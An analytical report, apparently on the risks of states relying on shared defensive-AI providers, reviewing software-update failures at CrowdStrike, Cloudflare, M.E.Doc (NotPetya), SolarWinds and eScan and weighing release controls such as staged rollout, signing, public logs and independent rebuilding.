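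The scans detected disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data. Four researchers then worked out what each of the 1,098 disrupted services was for, sometimes by reading the source code of a login page. They classed 239 (about 22%) as directly concerned with patients, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and sending documents with patients moving to another hospital. Another 169 supported the running of the hospital, such as staff rotas, and 58 supported research. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages and test systems, or impossible to identify.

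These numbers could be too high or too low. The researchers attributed the disruptions to CrowdStrike because of their timing, and a few hospitals would have had trouble that day anyway. Some staff may also have been able to reach records that looked unavailable from outside. But the scans covered only Epic's customers and could not detect much of what hospitals keep behind firewalls or in the cloud, so they may have missed many disruptions. The study did not measure whether any patient came to harm. It does show that, without any attack on the hospitals that day, a mistake in one provider's rule file coincided with failures at a third of those it covered.

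### A file that grew too long

Cloudflare can protect a website without installing anything on the customer's machines. The customer directs its web address to Cloudflare, and every visit then passes through Cloudflare's servers, which block attacks and forward the rest. It is a hosted service, like most arrangements through which states now receive defensive AI. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. Customers use the scores to decide what to block.

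The model needs a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request that it takes into account. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because bots change their behaviour quickly. On 18 November 2025 at 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database from which the file is built. The change let users see some underlying tables that had been hidden. The query that built the file searched for a table by name without specifying the database, so it now found two tables of that name and listed features more than once.

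Cloudflare (2025) says that the file doubled in size, but also that the model normally uses about 60 features and the bad file had more than 200, which would be more than a tripling. The software on Cloudflare's servers sets aside memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of this software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version detected that the file was too long but had no code to handle that case, so it crashed and visitors got an error page. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away large numbers of real people, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

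The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test caught the problem at 11:31. Finding the cause took nearly three hours. The engineers were making the database change gradually, and only the updated parts of the database produced a bad file. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing again. Internal errors don't usually behave this way, so the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence, which strengthened that suspicion. At 14:24 Cloudflare stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 it had restored an older one and most traffic was flowing again. The last services recovered at 17:06.

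The engineers had rolled out their database change gradually, as good practice recommends, but the file that the database produced still went everywhere at once. Staging the release of one component does not protect against faults in another component that depends on it.

Some customers redirected their web addresses away from Cloudflare before the outage was fixed. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the first of them did this at about 11:48, when the company publicly acknowledged the problem. This brought their sites back online but left them less protected, without Cloudflare's bot management and other services. Many customers may not have been able to switch, because the outage also stopped most of them from logging in to the dashboard where they manage their Cloudflare settings. Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for organisations that had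 improvised, such as who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them.

ThousandEyes also lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the services that the outage affected. Both companies had trouble at the same time that morning because of a file that neither had written, even though they are independent in most respects and a state with contracts at both might think of them that way.

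### A protective change that caused an outage

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a flaw that researchers had found in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in, and the React team gave it the maximum severity rating of 10.0, as TechInformed reported. Cloudflare's firewall could block such attacks, but it held only the first 128 kilobytes of a request in memory for inspection. Many React sites accept requests of up to one megabyte, so Cloudflare decided to raise its limit to match.

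Cloudflare introduced this first change gradually. During the rollout, its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so they turned it off. They used a different system to do this, which sends settings to every server within seconds, not in stages.

According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers had turned off the tool with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. They followed the normal procedure and had used the kill switch many times before, but never on a rule that ran a further set of rules. The old version of the server software correctly skipped the rule, then tried to process the results that the rule would have produced. Because there were none, the software returned an error for every request it was handling. This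 bug had been in the code for years.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and it had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. During those 25 minutes, the outage affected only websites that were still on the old version and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The same post later says that both outages caused errors for nearly all customers, which is hard to reconcile with the 28%.

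The new version, which had crashed in November, had no trouble in December. Running two versions made both outages less severe, although Cloudflare was doing so only because it hadn't finished replacing the old one. The protection was limited, since both versions went wrong in November when they received the same bad file. Still, the outages suggest that a single provider could offer its customers some diversity if it maintained two sets of software.

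### Data that escaped the checks on code

In all three cases, a small change exposed a mistake already in the software. CrowdStrike's sensor had the mismatch from February to July, and Cloudflare's kill switch bug was much older. The code had passed its tests and run without trouble on customers' machines or Cloudflare's servers until a new rule, list or setting made it do something it had never done before.

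Both companies already released new code in stages, but they treated the files that their code reads as data, which could go out faster and with fewer checks. In a later post, Cloudflare called its ability to change settings worldwide within seconds the "core commonality" of its two outages. The system involved gets a change to 90% of its servers in that time. Cloudflare built it this way because a customer under attack wants a new firewall rule to work immediately.

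The distinction between code and data makes less sense when the data determines what a program in the kernel does next than when it is a list of telephone numbers. A company may also check its own data less carefully than data from others. After the November outage, Cloudflare promised to check the files it generates itself as carefully as files from users.

The two companies lacked different safeguards, however. CrowdStrike's sensor did not check the length of the list. Cloudflare's software did in November, and the check worked, but the software could only respond to a file that failed it by crashing. Adding checks is therefore not enough. Somebody also has to decide whether a defence that receives a bad file should stop all traffic, let everything through, or go back to the last file that worked.

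At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that the security company Symantec had crashed its customers' Windows machines with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in steps, moved code out of the kernel and built a way to return a machine automatically to its last working state. Seventeen years later CrowdStrike was still sending this kind of content to all its customers at once, and Cloudflare was doing much the same sixteen months after CrowdStrike's outage. Both have since changed their practice, and Cloudflare says it has finished the work that would have avoided its two outages. A state that relies on two providers may still be somewhat less safe than it hopes, because companies with completely separate software can release updates in the same risky way.

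### What limited the damage

CrowdStrike's quick withdrawal of the faulty file spared the machines that had not yet downloaded it, but most of those that had already crashed had to be repaired by hand. About 99% of sensors were back online only on 29 July. Cloudflare took longer to find its mistake in November, but once it had a good file, it could repair its own servers without anyone visiting the customers. The provider of a hosted service can send out a fix as fast as the fault spread, while a faulty program on a state's own machines may cut the connection needed to deliver the fix.

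Most of the other limits on the damage were accidental. CrowdStrike's file could not harm Macs or Linux machines, and many Windows computers were off or belonged to organisations that used a competitor. Cloudflare's customers were split between two versions of its software, and the December outage did not affect its separate network in China.

A group of states that shared one provider might unintentionally remove several of these limits. The group could sensibly require all members to run the newest version on the same approved type of machine, switched on day and night. Each rule would make ordinary attacks harder, but together they would let a faulty file affect almost every member.

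## Compromised updates: NotPetya, SolarWinds and eScan

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare tried to end their outages as quickly as they could, but an attacker who controls the update channel tries to obstruct the repair. In June 2017, the NotPetya attackers used updates to a Ukrainian accounting program to destroy data in dozens of countries. In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service used updates from SolarWinds, a Texan software company, to spy on American government agencies and other customers. In January 2026, unknown attackers used updates to eScan, an Indian antivirus product, to put malware on its customers' machines.

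The victims of these attacks depended on their vendors' update channels much as a state depends on its AI provider's, and investigators have reconstructed large parts of each attack. However, eScan was the only security product among those compromised, and none of the attackers tampered with an AI model.

### NotPetya came through an accounting program

Ukrainian firms use M.E.Doc to keep their accounts and deal with the tax authorities. About 80% of the country's businesses had it in 2017, according to Talos, Cisco's threat research group.

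ESET, a Slovak security company, examined all the updates that M.E.Doc released that year up to the attack. At least three of them, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, contained a backdoor (hidden code that lets an outsider control a machine). Eleven other updates between those dates did not. The attackers had built the backdoor into one of the program's legitimate components, and ESET thought it very unlikely that they could have done this without the source code.

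Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an official number. The backdoor first copied all the numbers it found in the program's data, so the attackers could tell exactly whose machine they had reached. It also took email passwords. It sent all this to M.E.Doc's own update server, hidden in the program's routine checks for a new version, and received commands the same way. Anyone watching the network would have seen an accounting program contacting its maker every two minutes.

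The attackers therefore needed control of the real update server as well. M.E.Doc's maker gave Cisco Talos access to its logs and code. Talos found a remote-control tool, dated 31 May, on the company's website and signs that somebody had stolen an administrator's credentials. On the morning of 27 June, the intruder logged in and changed the server's settings so that it forwarded customers' requests to another machine the attackers controlled. That machine answered requests from 09:12 to 12:31 UTC, and Talos saw no new organisation infected before or after that period. The intruder then restored the old settings, and somebody wiped the other machine the same evening.

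During those hours the attackers sent out NotPetya, a program that encrypts a computer's data so that its owner can't read it. Judging by the server logs, the update of 22 June carried only the backdoor, and NotPetya followed on 27 June when the attackers gave the command. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study for the US Department of Energy, instead describes NotPetya as lying dormant in the update until it went off five days later. If NotPetya did arrive separately, the attackers could have used their access for something else until the last morning. Customers who had installed the June update had a spying tool on their computers for up to five days without noticing, and the attackers needed only minutes to use it for a destructive attack.

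The attackers may have tried something similar in May. Three days after the 15 May update, they sent out other ransomware, which infected few machines. ESET suspects that M.E.Doc's developers accidentally spoiled the attack when they released a clean update on 17 May. The attackers probably hadn't expected that update, which removed the backdoor for most customers who installed it.

### How it spread beyond M.E.Doc's customers

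Once NotPetya was running on one machine, it no longer needed the update channel to spread. It could exploit flaws in Windows to reach other machines on the same network. It also collected login credentials and used them with ordinary Windows administration tools to run itself on other machines. This second method works even on fully patched machines, because it looks like ordinary administration.

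Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had the Ukrainian tax software M.E.Doc on a server in its Ukrainian office. An administrator logged in to that server on 26 June, which let NotPetya steal the administrator's credentials the next day. According to Idaho National Laboratory, NotPetya then spread through Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes and had encrypted the infected machines within about an hour. Cranes and entry gates had problems at 17 port terminals. Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers, almost none of which can have needed M.E.Doc. Its former technology chief put the total cost at $350 million.

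Early in the attack, Cisco Talos also saw infections in organisations with no known connection to Ukraine. It eventually traced all the initial installations to M.E.Doc, so these organisations were probably infected through a Ukrainian office or partner that nobody had considered a risk. A list of M.E.Doc's customers would have been a poor guide to which computers were in danger.

NotPetya demanded $300 in bitcoin from each victim, but the ransom demand was a disguise. ESET found that the attackers had made data recovery very unlikely, and Cisco's researchers had high confidence that their aim was destruction rather than money. The ransom note on the screen made the attack obvious, but ESET described the backdoor only afterwards.

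### What NotPetya cost

Idaho National Laboratory, citing earlier publications, reports that NotPetya infected machines in at least 65 countries and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. About three quarters of the reported infections were in Ukraine, where the police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies. That is a small number for a program used by 80% of the country's businesses. Some victims surely never reported their losses, and machines that were off or had missed the June update could not receive the command. Still, the attackers did this damage without hitting most of the firms served by the update channel they used.

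Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found in *Pirates without Borders* that the disruption from NotPetya spread from infected firms to their customers and amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold. A factory whose own computers are fine can still lose sales if its parts are stuck in a port that has stopped working. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Cash reserves and bank credit helped firms through the disruption, and some changes to supply chains lasted.

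Multiplying the $10 billion by four would be a mistake, because the study measured profits and the $10 billion may already include some losses of this kind. The finding about alternatives matters more for states. Although it concerns suppliers of goods and services rather than security software, it gives some evidence that a second source limits the damage even for those who were never attacked. It also means that a state outside a shared defence can still lose money when that defence fails, if its ports or banks depend on members.

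The NotPetya attackers could run any program they liked at most Ukrainian companies, and they gave up that access for one day of destruction. Cisco Talos judged, with moderate confidence, that they would not have done so unless they had similar access to their most important targets or could easily get it. An attacker with hidden access to an update channel can usually learn more by keeping it than by using it for sabotage. This probably protects a shared provider's customers from sabotage in peacetime, but in a war, one day of failure may be more useful to the attacker than years of espionage.

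### SolarWinds signed the backdoor itself

Many American federal agencies used SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor activity on their networks and manage the devices on them. SolarWinds first traced the attackers' break-in to 4 September 2019, as The Hacker News (2021) reported, but GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) cites the company's chief executive for an earlier date, January 2019. Either way, the attackers spent months inside the company before any customer received code from them.

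The SolarWinds attackers tampered with the company's build system. CrowdStrike analysed their tool while helping SolarWinds investigate, and describes it in *SUNSPOT*. SUNSPOT checked every second whether the server's build program was running. If the program was building Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, then restored the original when the build finished. A developer who reviewed the source code afterwards would therefore have found nothing wrong.

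The greatest danger for the attackers was a failed build, because developers would have investigated it. Before replacing the original file, SUNSPOT checked its fingerprint against the one the attackers expected, to make sure their version would fit. It also checked the replacement's fingerprint in case the file had been damaged. The attackers suppressed the warnings their code would have produced, and they gave SUNSPOT a way to finish its work before shutting down, because stopping halfway could have left a broken file.

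SolarWinds then signed the compromised component on 24 March 2020, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), and signed several such updates between March and May. The attackers did not need to steal the signing key, and a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

### Eighteen thousand customers and a few hundred targets

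The backdoor, which FireEye named SUNBURST, did nothing for 12 to 14 days after installation. It then looked for programs that researchers use to analyse malware, and waited if it found any. It also disabled certain security services. Its network traffic resembled that of a legitimate Orion feature for sending usage data to SolarWinds.

SUNBURST also let the attackers choose among the victims. It encoded the name of the customer's internal network as part of a web address, then looked up that address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The attackers controlled the DNS server that responded, so they could see from each lookup which organisation had installed the update. They could then send a response that directed SUNBURST to a server for further instructions or one that permanently disabled it.

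SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers had received a compromised update. SecurityWeek reported that only a few hundred of them, or one to two percent, appear to have interested the attackers enough to receive further malware. FireEye found that the attackers often set up separate servers for each of these victims, in the victim's own country and with names copied from the victim's network. Once they could log in with stolen credentials, they removed their backdoors. Deleting SUNBURST would therefore not have been enough to remove the attackers from these victims' networks.

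CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), issued that January with two intelligence bodies, said the SolarWinds attack was probably Russian in origin and intended to gather intelligence. By then the government had found fewer than ten federal agencies where the attackers had gone further than the initial backdoor. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) later put the number at nine. FireEye's list of victims also included governments and companies in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, so the attackers reached several states through one company.

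SolarWinds missed some chances to find the attack earlier. According to SC Media, the company later acknowledged two customer support enquiries that, in hindsight, seemed connected with it. In November 2020, about eight months after SolarWinds signed the compromised file, FireEye detected an intruder in its own network and traced the break-in to Orion. FireEye specialises in detecting intruders, and the attackers might have gone undetected for longer if they had not broken into its network.

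CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect their affected Orion products or switch them off. This was sensible, but it deprived the agencies of a tool for monitoring their networks while they were searching for intruders. A state that finds a backdoor in its defensive AI will face the same choice, and it will be harder if the AI is also the best tool for tracing the attackers. GAO found that agencies often shared information slowly after the attack, and that differences in the quality of their records limited the evidence investigators could collect.

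### An eScan update that blocked the repair

MicroWorld Technologies, eScan's maker, says that somebody gained access to one of its regional update servers and put a malicious file where customers' machines would download it. The incident occurred on 20 January 2026 and lasted about two hours. The company isolated the server within an hour of detecting the break-in and took its whole update system offline for more than eight hours. It told customers about the incident on 22 January. According to The Hacker News (2026), nobody knew how the attackers had got in.

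Gen Digital, the company behind Avast antivirus, discovered that other attackers had earlier intercepted eScan's updates on their way to customers and replaced them with malware.

The fullest technical account of the 2026 attack is Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026). The update replaced a program called Reload.exe, which other parts of eScan start automatically. The new version first tampered with eScan itself. It deleted some of the product's files, including a tool that eScan's support staff can use to repair machines remotely, and set the antivirus to ignore the folders where Windows keeps most of its programs. It also tried to redirect the addresses of eScan's update servers to a location with no updates.

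Kaspersky ran the malware on a test machine. eScan's self-protection stopped the malware from changing the addresses, but the machine still could not update afterwards. When the researchers tried to update it, they saw a message that the operation had completed successfully, although it had downloaded nothing. Another part of the malware kept resetting the date of the last update to a recent one, so that eScan would look up to date to a user who checked.

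MicroWorld therefore couldn't repair these machines by sending another update. It wrote a clean-up program, which customers had to request and run themselves. The company phoned some customers, but a customer who missed the news would have remained unprotected. As after the CrowdStrike crash, somebody had to apply the fix to each machine.

### Was eScan's signature valid?

Accounts of the eScan attack disagree on whether the attackers' file had a valid signature. Morphisec, the security company that made the attack public, said the file was signed with a compromised eScan certificate, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If the signature was valid, someone had probably stolen eScan's signing key or misused its signing service. Kaspersky, which published the certificate's serial number, calls the signature "fake, invalid". *When Security Software Becomes the Threat* (2026), by the security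 company Dream, links the file to an eScan certificate but reports that it was invalid in some checks, and does not settle the question.

Kaspersky is probably right, because others can repeat its check on the same file and Dream's result partly agrees with it. Morphisec may still have seen a real eScan certificate. If an attacker copies a signature from a genuine file to a malicious one, the certificate still names the real company, but the signature no longer matches the file. This would explain all three accounts, though none of the companies has confirmed it.

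The malicious eScan file had an invalid signature, so the attackers probably didn't have the signing key and could not have made files that passed a proper check. eScan's software ran the file anyway, so it either did not check the signature or ignored the result. Checking the signature would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, because the signature on their compromised update was valid.

### How many machines the eScan attack reached

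MicroWorld says only a small subset of its customers received the file, and won't give a number. According to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise*, Morphisec says the attack targeted all of its own customers who run eScan. Both statements could be true, because those customers may be few or may have used the same regional server. Kaspersky found infection attempts on hundreds of machines, mostly in India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines.

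Kaspersky's figure is a minimum, because the company sees mainly machines that run its own software. The malware checked for Kaspersky's products, among others, and did not install its later stages if it found them, so the count gives little idea of what happened on machines protected only by eScan.

Another dispute concerns what the attackers did next. MicroWorld told SecurityWeek, in *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*, that it had no evidence of further malicious downloads, stolen data or remote access. It had involved its lawyers over Morphisec's report. Kaspersky's analysis shows that the malware could fetch more programs from the attackers' servers, with a second set of servers in reserve, but does not show that it did so on any particular machine. MicroWorld may therefore be right that nothing more happened, but it had just lost control of its update server, so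 its own assessment is not the most reliable evidence.

Dream, which sells security products, found the malware in what it calls "national environments in Southeast Asia" but does not say what this means. If these included government networks, the attackers had found a way into a state's systems through a little-known foreign antivirus company. Nobody has established who the attackers were or what they wanted.

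Kaspersky considered the eScan attack easy to detect because the attackers used common techniques and stayed out of the kernel. Antivirus software would have given them much deeper access. Morphisec noticed the malware on the day it arrived, and MicroWorld, eScan's developer, says its own monitoring found the break-in before anyone outside the company reported it.

### Why reach does not measure harm

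| | M.E.Doc and NotPetya | SolarWinds | eScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' way into the channel | Probably source code; update server, with stolen credentials | Build system | Regional update server |
| Compromised update to discovery | About ten weeks | About eight months | Less than a day |
| Customers or machines reached | Unknown; 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the program | Nearly 18,000 customers | Unknown; at least hundreds of machines |
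| Known further victims | More than 2,000 firms in Ukraine, and others in at least 65 countries | A few hundred customers, including nine US agencies | None confirmed |
| Purpose | Destruction | Espionage | Unknown |

The compromised SolarWinds update reached far more customers than the attackers harmed, whereas NotPetya harmed many machines that had never received an M.E.Doc update. Counting only the customers who received a compromised update would therefore overestimate the harm from SolarWinds and underestimate the harm from NotPetya.

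The SolarWinds attackers chose not to sabotage their victims, though they could have severely disrupted thousands of organisations in a single day. SUNBURST could delete files, stop programs, restart the machine and install anything else the attackers sent. The figure of 18,000 overstates how many organisations were spied on, but it is a reasonable first estimate of how many the attackers could have sabotaged in the spring of 2020. That number then fell as SUNBURST switched itself off where the attackers didn't want it. It is hard for a state to judge whether a quiet backdoor is meant for espionage or sabotage, because the same code can do both and its owner can change plans without sending another update.

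A spy also has good reasons to limit an attack's reach, since every additional victim is another chance of discovery. In 2026, other attackers limited their reach further when they tampered with files for AOMEI Backupper, a Windows backup program. Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, found that the tampering came in short bursts on isolated dates, after which the attackers immediately restored the genuine content. The researchers, who work for the software company ManageEngine, first saw it on two unrelated customers' machines in different countries. An investigator who downloaded the same files a day later would have found them clean. An attack like this might reach only a handful of machines, but it could still do serious harm if one of them belonged to a defence ministry.

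There is only modest evidence that having more customers looking for a compromise means it is found sooner. Nearly 18,000 customers took SolarWinds' compromised update, and none of them exposed the backdoor for eight months. But once FireEye found it, FireEye published a way to detect it that every customer could use. States with separate providers would not get that benefit from each other's discoveries, although they also would not have had the same backdoor.

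Repair time also varies far more than the number of machines affected. The machines CrowdStrike crashed kept their data, and nearly all were working again within ten days. NotPetya destroyed data, so its victims had to rebuild their systems. eScan's customers had working machines but a security product they could neither trust nor update.

The harm also depends on what is on the machines. In November 2026 an attacker sent fake updates to cPGuard, a security product for servers that host websites. cPGuard had full control over the roughly 2,950 servers it ran on, according to Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*. One such server often holds the websites of many businesses. The fake update copied passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. cPGuard's maker, OPSShield, could remove the hidden access the attacker had left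 because its update channel still worked. But stolen keys still work after the malware is gone, so each server's owner has to replace every key and password the attacker might have copied.

OPSShield counted about ten hours between the attacker's first probe and the fake update. The M.E.Doc attackers had worked for at least ten weeks, and those at SolarWinds for more than a year. OPSShield attributes the speed to AI tools, which let attackers read unfamiliar code and write attack programs in hours. This is plausible but uncertain, since the company does not yet know how the attacker obtained the key for uploading updates. OPSShield is also much smaller than the providers states would rely on, and probably easier to break into. If preparation does become this quick, attackers will lose less by using a compromised channel for destruction, because they can expect to find another one soon, and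 fewer will show the restraint that protected most of SolarWinds' customers.

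## Whether release controls would have stopped these failures

Release controls are the checks and waiting periods between a finished update and the machines that run it. Trying an update on a few machines first shows whether it does harm. Signatures, logs and independent rebuilding are meant to stop anyone from sending out a file that the provider didn't mean to release. CrowdStrike intended to send the file that crashed its customers' machines, and SolarWinds' backdoor ran for months without crashing anything, so no single control would have prevented both failures.

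### Sending the update to a few machines first

In a staged release, the provider updates one group of machines, often called a ring, at a time, then waits while those machines report crashes, false alarms and slow performance. If the reports exceed agreed limits, software automatically stops the release and restores the previous version. This automatic rollback would have helped Cloudflare in November 2025, when its engineers spent part of the outage investigating an attack they wrongly suspected.

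Machines that can't start can't receive the rollback, so a staged release helps by leaving only a few to repair by hand. CrowdStrike's fault occurred so reliably that releasing the update to a hundred machines first would have revealed it.

Detecting a rarer fault takes a larger release ring. Suppose an update crashes one machine in 10,000, and each machine's chance of crashing is independent of the others. The chance that a ring of *n* machines has no crashes is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. For 10,000 machines this is about 37%, so a ring of that size has about a 63% chance of revealing the fault. The provider needs about 30,000 machines for a 95% chance and about 46,000 for 99%. If the fault still slipped through in a scheme with eight million machines, it would crash about 800 of them, too few to be a catastrophe for any state. A fault that could stop a whole country would normally show up in a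 much smaller ring.

This assumes that the provider notices a single crash, but computers also crash for other reasons. If one machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, a ring of 30,000 has about 30 crashes, and the update adds three. The daily count typically varies by five or six by chance, so nobody would notice the extra three. For the extra crashes to exceed three standard deviations, the ring would need about 900,000 machines. The provider can avoid this problem if its crash reports identify the component that failed, which lets it ignore crashes unrelated to its product.

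The calculation also assumes that the ring resembles the rest of the machines. Suppose all the vulnerable machines are in one small state, which has 1% of the scheme's machines and an unusual language setting. The fault still affects one machine in 10,000 overall, but one in 100 in that state. A ring drawn only from the other states would not detect the fault, however large it was.

Finally, a ring reveals only harm that happens while the provider is watching. A 24-hour wait would have missed SUNBURST, which stayed dormant for about two weeks. Even a month would probably have been too short, because the backdoor caused no crashes after it activated.

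### The user's right to wait

Customers can choose to install each update a day, a week or a version after everyone else. This would have protected them from CrowdStrike's faulty file if the company had let them delay rapid response content. It would also have protected eScan's customers, since the malicious file was available for only about two hours.

However, waiting helps a state only if somebody else goes first. If all 20 members of a scheme wait a day, the release is delayed by a day and nobody has tested it in the meantime. Users of a hosted service usually have no right to delay an update. The nearest equivalent is offered by some AI companies, which let customers keep using a version of a model labelled by date for a while, though the filters around the model may still change.

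### Shared keys and public logs

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) describes how the Falcon sensor checks a channel file. The sensor connects only to a server with the certificate it expects. It downloads the file together with its fingerprint, and compares the two both on arrival and before each later use. On 19 July 2024 these checks can only have confirmed that the faulty file was genuine. They also leave a gap, at least as CrowdStrike describes them. The file and the fingerprint come from the same cloud, so an attacker who controlled that cloud could supply a matching pair. (Such a file could not contain a program, but it could perhaps still make the sensor overlook an intruder.)

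The Update Framework, a design that university researchers and developers of the Tor anonymity network published in 2010, assumes that attackers will eventually steal some key, so it divides the signing work among several sets of keys. One set of keys signs the list of current files and their fingerprints. Another signs a short-lived statement that this list is the newest, so an attacker can't keep machines on an old, vulnerable version by sending them old files. A root set, kept offline, determines which other keys the machines trust and can replace a stolen one. Each set can have a threshold, such as three signatures out of five, and machines refuse anything with fewer.

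Several states could hold some of the keys needed to sign an update. Suppose seven members hold one each, and an update needs five of their signatures as well as the provider's. An attacker would have to steal keys from the provider and five governments. But any three members who were slow, offline or in a dispute with the others could block an urgent fix. If only three members had to sign, blocking a fix would take five missing members, but an attacker would need keys from only three governments and the provider.

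The internet's domain name system has a precedent for this. The key that anchors its signatures is kept at two secure sites in the United States. Each site has seven volunteers from around the world, and at least three of them must attend before anyone can use the key there. These signing ceremonies take place about four times a year, whereas a security provider may send out new rules every hour. States could realistically hold the root keys and approve new versions of the program, but they would have to leave the hourly rule updates to the provider.

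Their signatures would also add little protection if the ministries signed without checking the update. A ministry that approves whatever the provider sends would have approved the SolarWinds update that contained the backdoor. If each ministry first ran each update on a hundred of its own machines, its signature would at least show that the update hadn't crashed them.

A public release log makes secret updates harder. The provider enters the fingerprint of every release in a list that anyone can read, and machines install only files whose fingerprints are listed. Each new entry changes a short summary of the whole list, so the provider can't quietly remove or alter an old entry if outsiders have kept earlier summaries. Several states could keep copies and regularly compare their summaries to check that the provider is showing them all the same list.

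Such a log would most help a state that fears the provider's own government will put pressure on the provider. The provider could not send that state a special version without leaving a record. A log would also have hampered the attackers who tampered with AOMEI Backupper in short bursts, because either machines would have refused the altered files or investigators would have found them in the log. But a log doesn't show whether a file is safe, and somebody has to read it.

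### Rebuilding the program from source

Independent rebuilding tests whether the file customers receive comes from the source code the developers reviewed. A second team builds the program on its own machines, using the same source code and build tools, and compares the fingerprints of the two files. If they differ, the release stops until somebody can explain why.

Before a second team can check a program by rebuilding it, the provider has to remove harmless differences between builds. Build tools often insert the time, a folder name or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them, so two builds of the same program can differ even when nobody has tampered with either. The provider must also let the second team see the source code, which many companies regard as their most valuable secret. Kaspersky nevertheless lets governments rebuild its products at review centres, which it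 started opening in 2018 after the US government had barred its software from federal agencies.

A group of states could share this work. Three might each run a build centre, with separate staff and machines, and sign a release only if their own build matched the provider's. The builds could run while the first ring tested the same version, so they need not add much delay. Small members could rely on these centres as long as they trusted at least one.

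Rebuilding doesn't detect a backdoor that a bribed developer put in the source code, or one hidden in a build tool that all the centres use. It also works poorly for AI models, because their weights come from training, and another team can't easily get identical weights by repeating it.

### The controls against the five cases

In the table, "caught" means the control would probably have stopped the update before it reached most users, and "slowed" means the attackers could probably have bypassed it with more time or effort. For all the marks, we assume that the provider had applied the control to the relevant file and that the signers checked only whether the file was genuine.

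| Control | CrowdStrike | Cloudflare, 2025 | M.E.Doc | SolarWinds | eScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release with automatic rollback | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| User waits a week | Caught | Not available | Slowed | Missed | Caught |
| Code signing, with machines refusing invalid files | Missed | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Caught |
| Several key holders | Missed | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Caught |
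| Public release log | Missed | Missed | Slowed | Missed | Caught |
| Independent rebuilding | Missed | Missed | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |

The marks for M.E.Doc are the least certain, since nobody has established where the attackers inserted their backdoor. If they altered finished files on the update server, signing with a key kept elsewhere would have stopped them until they got access to the key, but it would not have stopped them if they inserted the backdoor before the files were signed. The clean updates between the compromised ones suggest that the developers' source code was clean, in which case a rebuild from it would have produced a file different from the one released.

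A customer who installed M.E.Doc's updates a week late would have escaped NotPetya, because on 27 June that customer would still have been running a clean version. But the same customer would have run the backdoored updates of April or May for a while, and the attackers could have waited another week before striking.

The eScan attackers put their file directly on an update server, so they bypassed any release rings the company might have had. Their attack was also the easiest of these failures to stop, since eScan's software only had to reject a file with an invalid signature.

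Together, staged release and independent rebuilding would have caught all five failures, though M.E.Doc is less certain. They are less useful for a hosted service, because the customer never receives a file to compare with a rebuilt copy. A state using such a service would have to trust the provider or rely on inspectors with access to the provider's systems.

### What waiting costs

While an update is in the first ring, it protects only the machines in that ring. Suppose a scheme has eight million machines, and being a day behind on detection rules lets attackers into 80 more of them each day. Suppose also that one update every 1,000 days would crash all eight million, which averages 8,000 crashes a day. If a day's wait prevents all of them, it prevents 100 crashes for every extra break-in.

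These figures are invented, and a hundred crashes aren't necessarily worse than one break-in. A technician may need half an hour to repair a crashed computer, while an intruder in a foreign ministry can do damage for years. But the wait could be an hour instead of a day. That would reveal nearly any fault that crashes machines immediately, and at the same rate it would allow only three or four break-ins a day. Since most of the benefit of staging against this kind of fault comes from the first hour, skipping it is hard to justify even in an emergency.

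The WannaCry ransomware attack of 12 May 2017 is the usual warning against delaying security updates. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited in March. The National Audit Office found that the English health service's IT body sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install patches, but the organisations WannaCry affected had not done so.

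Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital records to measure the harm. WannaCry infected 34 hospital trusts, the bodies that run England's hospitals and ambulances. Their admissions fell by about 6% during the week of the attack, and they cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments. The researchers valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. They found no increase in deaths in emergency departments, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm. But the health department put lost output at £19 million and IT support at more than £73 million, most of it to recover data and restore systems.

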